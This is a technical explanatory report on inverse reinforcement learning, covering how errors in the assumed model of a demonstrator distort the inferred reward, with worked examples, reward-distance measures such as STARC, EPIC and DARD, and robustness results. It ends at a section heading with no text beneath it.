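# How far a demonstrator's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before inverse reinforcement learning infers the wrong reward

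## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what must it assume about the demonstrator?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing that can happen, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it. Economists do something similar when they infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases, but they mostly study single choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences in which each decision affects the next. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers have used it to teach robots from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice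 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify Google Maps as the largest published application, where researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn what travellers want from a route.

Behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants. A person who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food, may not know that the place is open, or may not have thought about dinner yet. To infer a preference from this behaviour, the learner (the inference algorithm) needs an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. For people, any such assumption simple enough to write down is partly false. This report is about how false it can be before the inferred reward is also wrong.

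### A decision process in miniature

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. For example, an office worker at noon is in one *state*, at her desk, and has three possible *actions*. She can go to the canteen and eat, for a reward of 3. She can eat the sandwich in her bag, for a reward of 1. Or she can walk to a café, though the walk itself earns no reward. The café is open with probability 0.8, in which case she eats a meal worth 5, and shut with probability 0.2, in which case she gets nothing. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

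A *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Let hers be 0.5, which is steep but keeps the arithmetic easy. A *policy* gives the probability with which she takes each action in each state. The last piece is Q∗(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

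Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

where R is the reward function, s′ is the next state, E is the average over the transition probabilities, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. For the canteen Q∗ is 3 and for the sandwich it is 1. For the café it is 0 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 2. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q∗, so she should go to the canteen. With a discount rate of 0.9 the café would be worth 3.6 and she should walk, although her taste in food would be just the same.

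In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell formalised the problem two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal, and found that many do. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. So some ambiguity remains even if the learner's assumption about the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour it observes) is exactly right.

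### Three models of the demonstrator

A *behavioural model* maps each reward function to a policy, specifying how an agent with that reward behaves. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats three such models as standard because most algorithms in the field are based on one of them.

The optimality model, which Ng and Russell used, assumes that the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q∗. Taken literally, this assumption is brittle. If the office worker eats in the canteen on four days and at the café on the fifth, the learner can only conclude that the two are exactly equally good. If the worker has a sandwich one day the following week, the learner must conclude that all three are equally good. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had the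 same problem with a simulated helicopter. They generated five deliberately noisy attempts at hovering and looked for a cost function (a negative reward) that would make those attempts optimal. There was none, and the controller they obtained this way flew badly.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for lapses. The demonstrator may take any action, but takes better ones more often:

π(a | s) = exp(β · Q∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q∗(s, a′))

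Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. Ramachandran and Amir used this formula in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) and described β as the observer's degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the formula a stronger justification for a single choice. It shows that if an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some margin, the distribution that assumes the least beyond this is the Boltzmann distribution, with a lower β for a larger shortfall.

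In the maximal causal entropy model, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced, the demonstrator maximises something other than reward alone:

E[ Σ γᵗ · ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α · H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

The sum runs over time steps t. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when the choice of action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely, and α is a positive weight. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in the place of β and with a "soft" value in the place of Q∗:

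Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · α · log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / α) ]

This equation differs from the Bellman equation only in replacing the maximum over future actions with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which gives some weight to every future action instead of counting only the best one. Ziebart and colleagues point out that restoring the maximum gives the ordinary method for finding an optimal policy.

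For the office worker, whose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1, the models predict these policies:

| Model | Canteen (3) | Café (2) | Sandwich (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Maximal causal entropy, α = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The second row comes from dividing e³ = 20.1, e² = 7.4 and e¹ = 2.7 by their sum, 30.2. The fourth row is identical because a demonstrator who values entropy would choose the same mixed policy. Going to the canteen every day earns a reward of 3 but has zero entropy, for a total of 3. The mixed policy earns a reward of only 2.58 but has an entropy of 0.83, for a total of 3.41.

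The two noisy models agree here because the worker has just one real decision, so there is no future randomness to value. With several decisions, the models differ. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a driver who has three equally good routes. One is a direct road, and the other two share a first stretch and then fork. A Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good options at the first junction and takes each half of the time, so the direct road gets 50% of the trips and the forked routes get 25% each. In the maximum entropy model, every route gets a third. The 2008 model spreads probability over whole routes, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that it is equivalent to the causal version when actions have certain outcomes. The soft value accounts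 for the difference between the two drivers. With α = 1 and no discounting, having two equally good ways on from the fork adds log 2, about 0.69, to the value of heading there, which makes the driver twice as likely to turn towards the fork as to take the direct road.

Skalse and Abate partly defend the idea that people value having more options. A traveller who knows that she makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections she could miss, and an entropy bonus roughly captures her caution. But Rawat and Rust write that, from an economist's standpoint, it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of a policy at all. They also show that Rust's models of dynamic discrete choice, from the late 1980s, give the same choice probabilities as an entropy bonus does, without assuming a taste for randomness. Everyone in those models chooses the best option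 every time, but part of each person's reward is a passing preference that the observer cannot see.

Gleave and Toyer instead interpret the entropy term as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. On the day she had the sandwich, the worker either made a mistake or had a good reason that nobody recorded. Both explanations give the same probabilities, so we cannot distinguish them by observing her lunches, however many we observe.

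### When the assumed model is not the real one

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem with two functions. The demonstrator has a true reward R∗ and behaves according to some behavioural model g, so that the learner observes the policy g(R∗). The learner assumes a behavioural model f. It searches for a reward whose f-policy matches what it saw, and returns an inferred reward R_H for which

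f(R_H) = g(R∗)

The learner's model is correctly specified if f and g are the same function, and *misspecified* if they differ. This setup assumes that the learner has unlimited data, so further observation will not remove any error that remains in R_H.

Suppose now that the driver prefers the direct road by 0.5 over either of the forked routes, and that she behaves as the maximal causal entropy model describes, with α = 1. She then takes the direct road on 45.2% of her trips and each of the forked routes on 27.4%, so 54.8% of her trips turn towards the fork. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 calculates the difference between the two Q∗ values as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, log(0.548 / 0.452), which is 0.19. It therefore infers that the road to the fork is better by 0.19, when the direct road is actually better by 0.5.

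The inferred reward reverses the order of her preferences. The learner cannot detect the error from the data, because a Boltzmann-rational driver with that reward would turn towards the fork on 54.8% of trips and split evenly after it, which is exactly what the learner observed. The two models are also similar, since both describe a noisy but mostly sensible driver and they are indistinguishable on a single decision.

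### Copying a person and finding out what she wants

Whether the flipped preference does any harm depends on what the inferred reward is for. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish apprenticeship learning, which aims to act as an expert does, from reward learning, where the reward itself is of interest. For apprenticeship learning, a wrong reward can be good enough. A robot driver that acts Boltzmann-rationally on the inferred reward above will make the same trips as the human, in the same proportions.

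A more general guarantee of this kind holds when the true reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of a route, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, with unknown weights. Ziebart and colleagues fit their model so that the learner's average feature counts match the demonstrator's. The learner then earns as much of the true reward as the demonstrator did, whatever the true weights are, even if its estimate of those weights is quite wrong.

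That protection covers copying and little else. A navigation system that uses the inferred reward to plan the *best* route will send the driver towards the fork on every trip. Predictions about new circumstances, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a reward function, are also unprotected. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had varied so little that past data could not show the effect of lowering it. The economists inferred what car owners want from how they behaved under the existing tax, then computed what they would do under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Imitating Danish car owners could not have produced that result, and if the inferred preferences are wrong, the result is unreliable too.

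Preference inference is also the use that matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Reward functions written by hand tend to have loopholes. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp things safely and a language model that should stay polite. For either one, they say, it is extremely hard to write a reward that can't be maximised in some unintended way. Learning the reward from human behaviour is an attractive alternative, but a system that optimises a learned reward has the same problem as the navigation system above. The better it is at optimising, the more fully it acts on any errors in that reward.

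The assumption extends beyond demonstrations. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback by asking people to compare pairs of answers and fitting a reward function to their choices. The standard method assumes that the raters are Boltzmann-rational, so with β = 1, a rater choosing between answers with rewards of 3 and 2 prefers the better one 73% of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers usually use a single β for all the feedback. It proposes varying β according to how much each comparison can be trusted, because otherwise the reward function may include the raters' biases as if they were preferences.

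### How people depart from all three models

Nobody expects people to be optimal in complicated tasks, so the question is whether noise around the optimum describes their behaviour well enough. In an early test, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, then compared several models on 7,403 held-out trips. Predicting the fastest route got at least 90% of the distance right on 43% of trips, compared with 50% for a fitted Boltzmann-rational model and 53% for the maximum entropy model. These figures show that drivers do not simply minimise time. They are weaker evidence against the noisy models, because those models allow for drivers straying from the likeliest route, and because some of the misses must be due to road characteristics that the 22 recorded features left out.

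A more telling objection is that the Boltzmann-rational model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Under the model, a driver who has taken the same poor turning ten times in a row is no more likely to take it the eleventh time than the first. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that real people are consistent, so their past actions help to predict their future ones, and builds a model in which they do. It also reports that people in its experiments were generally close enough to optimal for that model to be useful, so the departure it describes is systematic but not enormous.

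All three standard models assume that the demonstrator weighs all future consequences, subject only to discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead, where the number depends on the situation. The participants were 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes held back from training, the model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes full-horizon planning. Some of the gain may come from flexibility, since a mixture of several planners can fit more behaviour than a single one. But flexibility seems unlikely to explain all of a gain of nine to ten percentage points, and the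 inferred planning depths also correlated with the participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness.

Better models of this sort reduce misspecification, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever eliminate it outside very narrow domains. A complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. It remains an open question whether a slight error in the behavioural model leads to only a slight error in the inferred reward or can lead to a large one.

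## When is an inferred reward wrong, and by how much?

Even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data, a learner can only narrow the reward down to a set of functions that all predict the same behaviour. Some differences within this set are harmless because they don't affect which policies the demonstrator would prefer. An inferred reward is wrong only if it differs from the true one in a way that changes those preferences.

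### Three changes that preserve preferences

To the office worker with a discount rate of 0.5, the café was worth 2: the walk earned nothing, and with probability 0.8 she got a meal worth 5. Suppose instead that she enjoys arriving at an open café, for a reward of 1, and that the meal is worth only 3. The café is then worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 × 3), which is again 2, and she behaves as before. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

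R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential is 2 at the open café and 0 everywhere else. Arriving there adds γ × 2 = 1 to the reward, and leaving subtracts 2 one step later, which discounting halves to 1, so the two cancel. Along any sequence of states, every term cancels in this way except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which the policy does not affect. If the process never ends, adding a constant to every reward is also potential shaping, with the same potential in all states.

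The second change, *S′-redistribution*, alters the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average:

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, S′) ]

S′ is the random next state. If the worker feels a pleasure of 1 on finding the café open and an annoyance of 4 on finding it shut, her average reward for the walk is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as if she felt nothing. S′-redistribution also permits any change to the reward of a transition that never happens.

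The third is *positive scaling*, R₂ = c · R₁ for some c above 0. If her lunches are worth 30, 20 and 10 instead of 3, 2 and 1, every policy gets ten times the reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The first two changes are harmless only at a particular discount rate and for particular transition probabilities. With a discount rate of 0.9, the original café is worth 3.6, more than the canteen's 3. The version with the pleasant arrival and the less rewarding meal is worth only 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.96, so the canteen becomes the better choice.

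### The same best policy or the same ranking

We can require an inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stronger requirement is that it has the same *policy order*, meaning that both rewards rank all policies the same way by expected reward.

Treating the three lunches as a single choice with immediate rewards shows the difference. In the order canteen, café, sandwich, the true reward is (3, 2, 1). An inferred reward of (3, 1, 2) passes the weaker test because the canteen is still best, but fails the stronger one because it ranks the sandwich above the café. If the canteen closes, a system that plans by the inferred reward will give her the sandwich when she would rather go to the café.

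The reward (3, 2.9, 1) ranks the three lunches correctly but still fails the stronger test. Policies can mix actions, and under the worker's true reward, the café and a coin toss between the canteen and the sandwich are both worth 2. Under (3, 2.9, 1), the café is better than the coin toss. The order of policies therefore also determines the relative sizes of the gaps between options, much as an economist can measure the strength of someone's preferences by offering her gambles.

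Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for each test. Two rewards have the same policy order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π. These changes preserve the policy order because shaping changes J(π) by the same amount for every policy, redistribution leaves it unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by a positive constant.

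Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are the only changes to the reward that preserve the order of policies, and a geometric picture helps to show why. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each transition. We can describe a policy by a list of the same length, which records how often the policy makes each transition, with later occurrences discounted. J(π) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. With |S| states and |A| actions, the lists have |S| × |A| × |S| entries, but the lists that belong to actual policies vary in only |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions. Shaping and redistribution account for all the remaining dimensions, in which a change to the reward changes J(π) by the same amount for every policy. Within the dimensions where policies vary, a policy's rank depends on how far it lies in the reward's direction, so two rewards can agree on every pair of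 policies only if they point the same way, which means that they differ there only by positive scaling.

The condition for having the same optimal policies is much looser. Choose any new long-run value ψ(s) for each state, then set the rewards so that the previously optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it:

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) + γ · ψ(S′) ] ≤ ψ(s), with equality exactly when a was optimal under R₁

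Skalse and Abate call this an optimality-preserving transformation. The other actions can fall short by any amount. For example, a reward of (3, −100, −100) has the same optimal policy as the worker's true reward.

### What a correct model can recover

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choice probabilities depend on the differences between the Q∗ values of the actions in a state. Potential shaping lowers all of those values by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences don't change. Redistribution doesn't change Q∗, because Q∗ averages over outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that these two changes to the reward, alone or combined, are the only ones that leave a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged, and that the same is true of the maximal causal entropy model.

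Under both noisy models, scaling the rewards changes the behaviour. If the worker's rewards double to 6, 4 and 2, she goes to the canteen on 86.7% of days instead of 66.5%, just as she would if β had doubled. A learner that does not know β cannot tell whether β or the rewards doubled, but this does not affect the policy order it infers, because scaling the rewards preserves that order. So if either noisy model is correct, every reward that fits the behaviour has the right policy order, at least for the environment and discount rate in which the learner observed the demonstrator.

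The optimality model recovers less information about the reward. A perfectly optimal worker goes to the canteen every day, which shows only that she likes it best. A noisier worker sometimes goes to the café or has a sandwich instead, and how often she chooses each option shows how much she likes it. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour can fail to determine how the reward ranks policies in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

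The learner can reliably infer even the set of optimal policies only if the demonstrator shows it all of her best actions. If the canteen and the café are equally good but she always goes to the canteen out of habit, the learner may conclude that the café is worse. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so all actions are equally good, but the demonstrator takes only some of them.

### Building a distance between rewards

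Both tests are all-or-nothing. To find out whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to a small error in the reward, we also need a way to measure the error in the reward.

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, does not reliably show how much the preferences they represent differ. The rewards (3, 2, 1) and (30, 20, 10) are 33.7 apart, although they represent the same preferences. But (0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and its negative are only 0.07 apart, although whatever one ranks highest, the other ranks lowest. Skalse and Abate object for this reason to an earlier analysis of misspecification by Joey Hong and colleagues, which measured error as Euclidean distance.

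Testing the inferred reward directly, without measuring its distance from the true reward, is also unsatisfactory. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward can be accurate on a set of test cases and fail once a system starts to optimise it, because optimisation leads to situations that the test cases did not cover. One can instead optimise the inferred reward and measure how well the resulting policy does by the true one, but this takes a lot of computation, and if the policy does badly, the optimiser may be the cause.

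Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which remove the effects of the three harmless changes and then measure the difference that remains. Skalse and Abate use the following version as their standard.

1. **Canonicalise.** Among all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from the given one, take the smallest, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares. In a single-state problem these changes can only add a constant, so the smallest version is the one centred on zero. This turns (3, 2, 1) into (1, 0, −1), and (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0).
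2. **Normalise.** Divide each result by its length, which here is √2 for both. This removes scaling and gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0).
3. **Halve the distance.** The Euclidean distance between these two is 1, so the STARC distance is 0.5. The halving keeps the result between 0 and 1.

After the second step both rewards have length 1, so the distance between them is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. The two rewards above are 60° apart, so their distance is 0.5. The distance ranges from 0, when the rewards rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order.

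The driver from the previous section is an example of a distance of 1. She preferred the direct road by 0.5, but the learner inferred that the road to the fork was better by 0.19. Both rewards treat the two forked routes as equal, so each ranks policies only by how often they take the direct road. Policies that take it more often rank higher under her reward and lower under the inferred one. Confusing two similar models of a noisy driver therefore produced the largest error the scale allows.

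Under the distance that Skalse and Abate (2024) define in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, orthogonal (unrelated) rewards are sin(45°), or about 0.71, apart. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, at which two rewards still have a good deal in common. Skalse and Abate nevertheless call 0.5 very large and say that it corresponds to nearly orthogonal rewards. They also write that almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart. This figure should be about 0.71 too, because two randomly chosen directions are nearly always close to orthogonal when there are many states and actions. The error makes a distance of 0.5 sound more alarming than it is, but doesn't affect the proofs.

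A *trivial* reward, under which all policies are equally good, lies at exactly 0.5 from every non-trivial reward. The first step reduces it to zero, so it can't be divided by its length, and the definition leaves it at zero. Every non-trivial reward is scaled to length 1, so its distance from zero is 1, which is then halved.

### How much reward a given distance can cost

The case for STARC rests on what it implies about *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by following the wrong reward function. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, and suppose a system moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good according to R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such moves,

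J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the loss in true reward. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the inequality limits the loss to a fraction of that gap. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss.

A distance is *complete* if the reverse holds as well: there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some move of this kind loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). Completeness rules out false alarms, where two rewards are far apart and yet no system could lose much by confusing them. (The definition also requires any two trivial rewards to be at distance 0.)

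Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. If we accept this definition of regret, there is therefore essentially one right way to measure the error in a reward.

We can calculate the worst loss exactly for the single choice of lunch. In this table, the true reward is (3, 2, 1), and the last column gives the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

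| Inferred reward | Angle | STARC distance | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (30, 20, 10) | 0° | 0 | 0% |
| (3, 2.9, 1) | 27° | 0.24 | 45% |
| (3, 1, 2) | 60° | 0.50 | 75% |
| (2, 3, 2) | 90° | 0.71 | 100% |
| (1, 2, 3) | 180° | 1 | 100% |
| (2, 2, 2), trivial | none | 0.50 | 100% |

Suppose the worker has been tossing a coin each day to choose between the canteen and the café. Under the inferred reward (3, 1, 2), this policy averages 2, the same as a sandwich every day, so a system that relies on that reward may switch her to sandwiches. The switch lowers her average true reward from 2.5 to 1. This loss of 1.5 is 75% of the gap of 2 between the best and worst policies, as shown in the third row. For this true reward, the worst-case share lost is between one and two times the distance, whatever the inferred reward.

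In larger problems the constants can be much worse. The proof of soundness relies on a bound: if two rewards differ by at most x on every transition, a policy's total discounted reward differs by at most x/(1 − γ) between them. A system that chooses by the wrong totals can lose up to twice that amount, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the one it rejects. With γ = 0.95, the maximum loss is 40x. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a distance of 0.05 does not by itself guarantee a loss of around 5%.

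This notion of regret is also strict, because it considers every switch between policies that is acceptable under the inferred reward, including switches between two mediocre ones. A planner that always reaches the optimum would lose nothing by using (3, 1, 2), because it would go straight to the canteen. The stricter standard suits systems that optimise imperfectly or under restrictions, as most do.

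### EPIC, DARD and later work

STARC was not the first attempt. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes potential shaping with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′) ]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over randomly drawn transitions, and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). In the single choice of lunch this agrees with STARC. The correlation between (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) is 0.5, and so is the distance.

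EPIC can misjudge how much two rewards differ when actions have several possible outcomes, because it does not use the environment's transition probabilities and so cannot account for S′-redistribution. Suppose the true and inferred rewards both include +1,000 for finding the café open and −4,000 for finding it shut. These terms average out to zero, so they affect no decision. But they dominate the correlation that EPIC computes, so the EPIC distance between the rewards will be close to zero even if they differ on every lunch. If only one of the rewards includes these terms, the distance will be large even though the rewards may not differ in any way that affects decisions.

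Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, under which the loss from optimising the inferred reward goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. Skalse and colleagues extend this bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, but show that it limits the loss only relative to the overall size of the numbers in the true reward. In the café example those numbers run to thousands, while the best and worst outcomes differ by only a few points, so the bound permits the worst outcome. By Skalse and colleagues' definitions, EPIC is neither sound nor complete. EPIC is deliberately designed not to require knowledge of how the environment works, which is an advantage. However, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the exact calculation needs the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

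In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from the environment's actual transition probabilities. DARD therefore better reflects what matters in a given environment, but they did not prove a regret bound for it, and impossible transitions can still affect the result. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. In their example, two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, though neither gives the agent any reason to prefer one policy to another.

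Skalse and colleagues also tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. A different norm (the way of measuring a list's length) raised the STARC figure to 0.873, while one combination of norms lowered the figure for EPIC's method to 0.052. STARC's advantage is moderate in these environments, so the main reason to prefer it is the guarantee.

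That experiment used a version of STARC that is easier to estimate than the smallest-sum-of-squares version. It fixes a policy, such as acting at random, and replaces each action's reward with how much better the action is than what that policy earns on average from the same state. A program can estimate this by sampling, without knowing the transition probabilities.

In large environments the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot arm, without the final halving, so distances ran from 0 to 2. The method gave a distance of 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping, where the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for the exact negative of the true reward, where the correct distance is 2. It still put the rewards in the right order, so it could help to choose between several inferred rewards, but not to measure how wrong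 each one is.

More recent work has not settled on a single distance. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses three, one of which is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies. That distance treats (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) as identical, which is reasonable if the reward is only used to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and Abate accept that STARC is a demanding standard and a weaker one might allow more reassuring theorems about misspecification.

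All of these distances compare an inferred reward with a known true one, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for evaluation where the data include the true rewards. Data from simulated demonstrators include them because the experimenter wrote the reward function. Nobody has a person's true reward, so for human demonstrators the distances are useful mainly in theorems that hold for every reward a person might have.

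## Can a tiny change in behaviour produce a very different reward?

A model of a person can be slightly wrong, in the seemingly natural sense that it always predicts nearly the right behaviour, and still lead a learner to infer a very wrong reward. This is true of nearly every model anyone would want to use.

### Allowing an error of ε

Let f again be the behavioural model that the learner assumes, and g the one that the demonstrator follows. Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all rewards R₁ and R₂:

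1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g produces is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g are different models.

Condition 1 is the most important. A learner that observes g(R₂) returns some R₁ for which f predicts the same behaviour, and condition 1 limits the learner's error to ε. Condition 3 ensures that such an R₁ exists, and condition 4 only ensures that f is in fact misspecified.

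Condition 2 requires the learner to be accurate when its model is correct. This matters even when the model is wrong, because it excludes learners that avoid mistakes only by luck. Suppose f predicts that people who slightly like spicy food and people who slightly dislike it will all order the medium curry, while real diners only ever order the hot or the mild one. The learner would misread a medium order, but it makes no mistakes because it never sees one.

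The optimality model fails condition 2 badly. If the office worker goes to the canteen every day, her rewards for canteen, café and sandwich could be (3, 2.99, 0) or (3, 0, 2.99), which are 0.86 apart in STARC distance. So for her choice of lunch, the optimality model is not ε-robust to any behavioural model when ε is below 0.86. Skalse and Abate prove that there is a threshold like this in every environment except the simplest.

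A learner can reduce its worst error by choosing a reward in the middle of the candidates. For example, the reward (3, 0, 0) is within 0.5 of every reward that puts the canteen first. But no rule for choosing among the candidates can bring the worst error below half the distance between the two furthest apart, so this can at most halve it.

### What the two noisy models tolerate

The Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models pass condition 2 easily, because under either of them, rewards that give the same policy are at distance 0. For models with this property, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when there is a transformation t that moves every reward by at most ε and satisfies

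g(R) = f(t(R)) for all R.

The demonstrator must therefore behave just as f predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. To prove the theorem, first suppose g has this form. A learner that observes g(R) then infers t(R) or an equivalent reward, which is at most ε from R. Conversely, suppose f is ε-robust to g, and let t(R) be a reward that the learner infers from g(R). By Condition 1, t(R) is within ε of R. The theorem nearly restates the definition, but it replaces a question about pairs of models with an easier one about changes to a reward.

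Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling are free, in any amount, because they leave the STARC distance at 0. Skalse and Abate show that for ε below 0.5, a transformation stays within ε if and only if it consists of free changes before and after one further change of limited size:

‖R − t(R)‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε)

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and c(R) is the canonicalised form of R.

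The sine comes from the geometry of c(R), drawn as an arrow of length L. Two arrows at an angle θ have a STARC distance of sin(θ/2), so an error of ε corresponds to an angle of 2 arcsin ε. The shortest move that turns the arrow through θ takes its tip straight to the nearest point on the new direction. This move meets the new direction at a right angle, so its length is L sin θ, and any shorter move turns the arrow by less than θ.

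An earlier conference paper by Skalse and Abate has sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)) instead, which is about half as large. The STARC distance is half the length of the straight line between the tips of the normalised arrows, so that line is 2ε long, but the earlier proof used ε. For the reward (3, 2, 1), whose canonicalised form (1, 0, −1) has length 1.41, an error of 0.1 allows a change of 0.28, compared with 0.14 under the older formula. The older limit is safe but rules out some departures that the models tolerate.

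Suppose the worker's colleagues like the café and sometimes persuade her to go, so that she chooses as if it were worth 2.28 instead of 2. With β = 1, she goes there on 30% of days rather than 24.5%. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers (3, 2.28, 1), which is only 0.08 from the truth.

But the size of the permitted change is proportional to the length of c(R), so it shrinks as the worker cares less. If her lunches are worth 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the same push of 0.28 makes the café look like her favourite, and the inferred reward is a distance of 0.49 from the true one. Robustness has to hold for every reward, so the models are not robust to any constant push towards the café, however small. If ε is 0, only the free changes are permitted. Of these, only scaling affects behaviour, and it has the same effect as changing β or α. The Boltzmann-rational model can therefore have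 the wrong β, and the maximal causal entropy model the wrong α, without any error in the inferred reward. Any other departure from the assumed behaviour can lead to some error.

### When similar behaviour guarantees a similar reward

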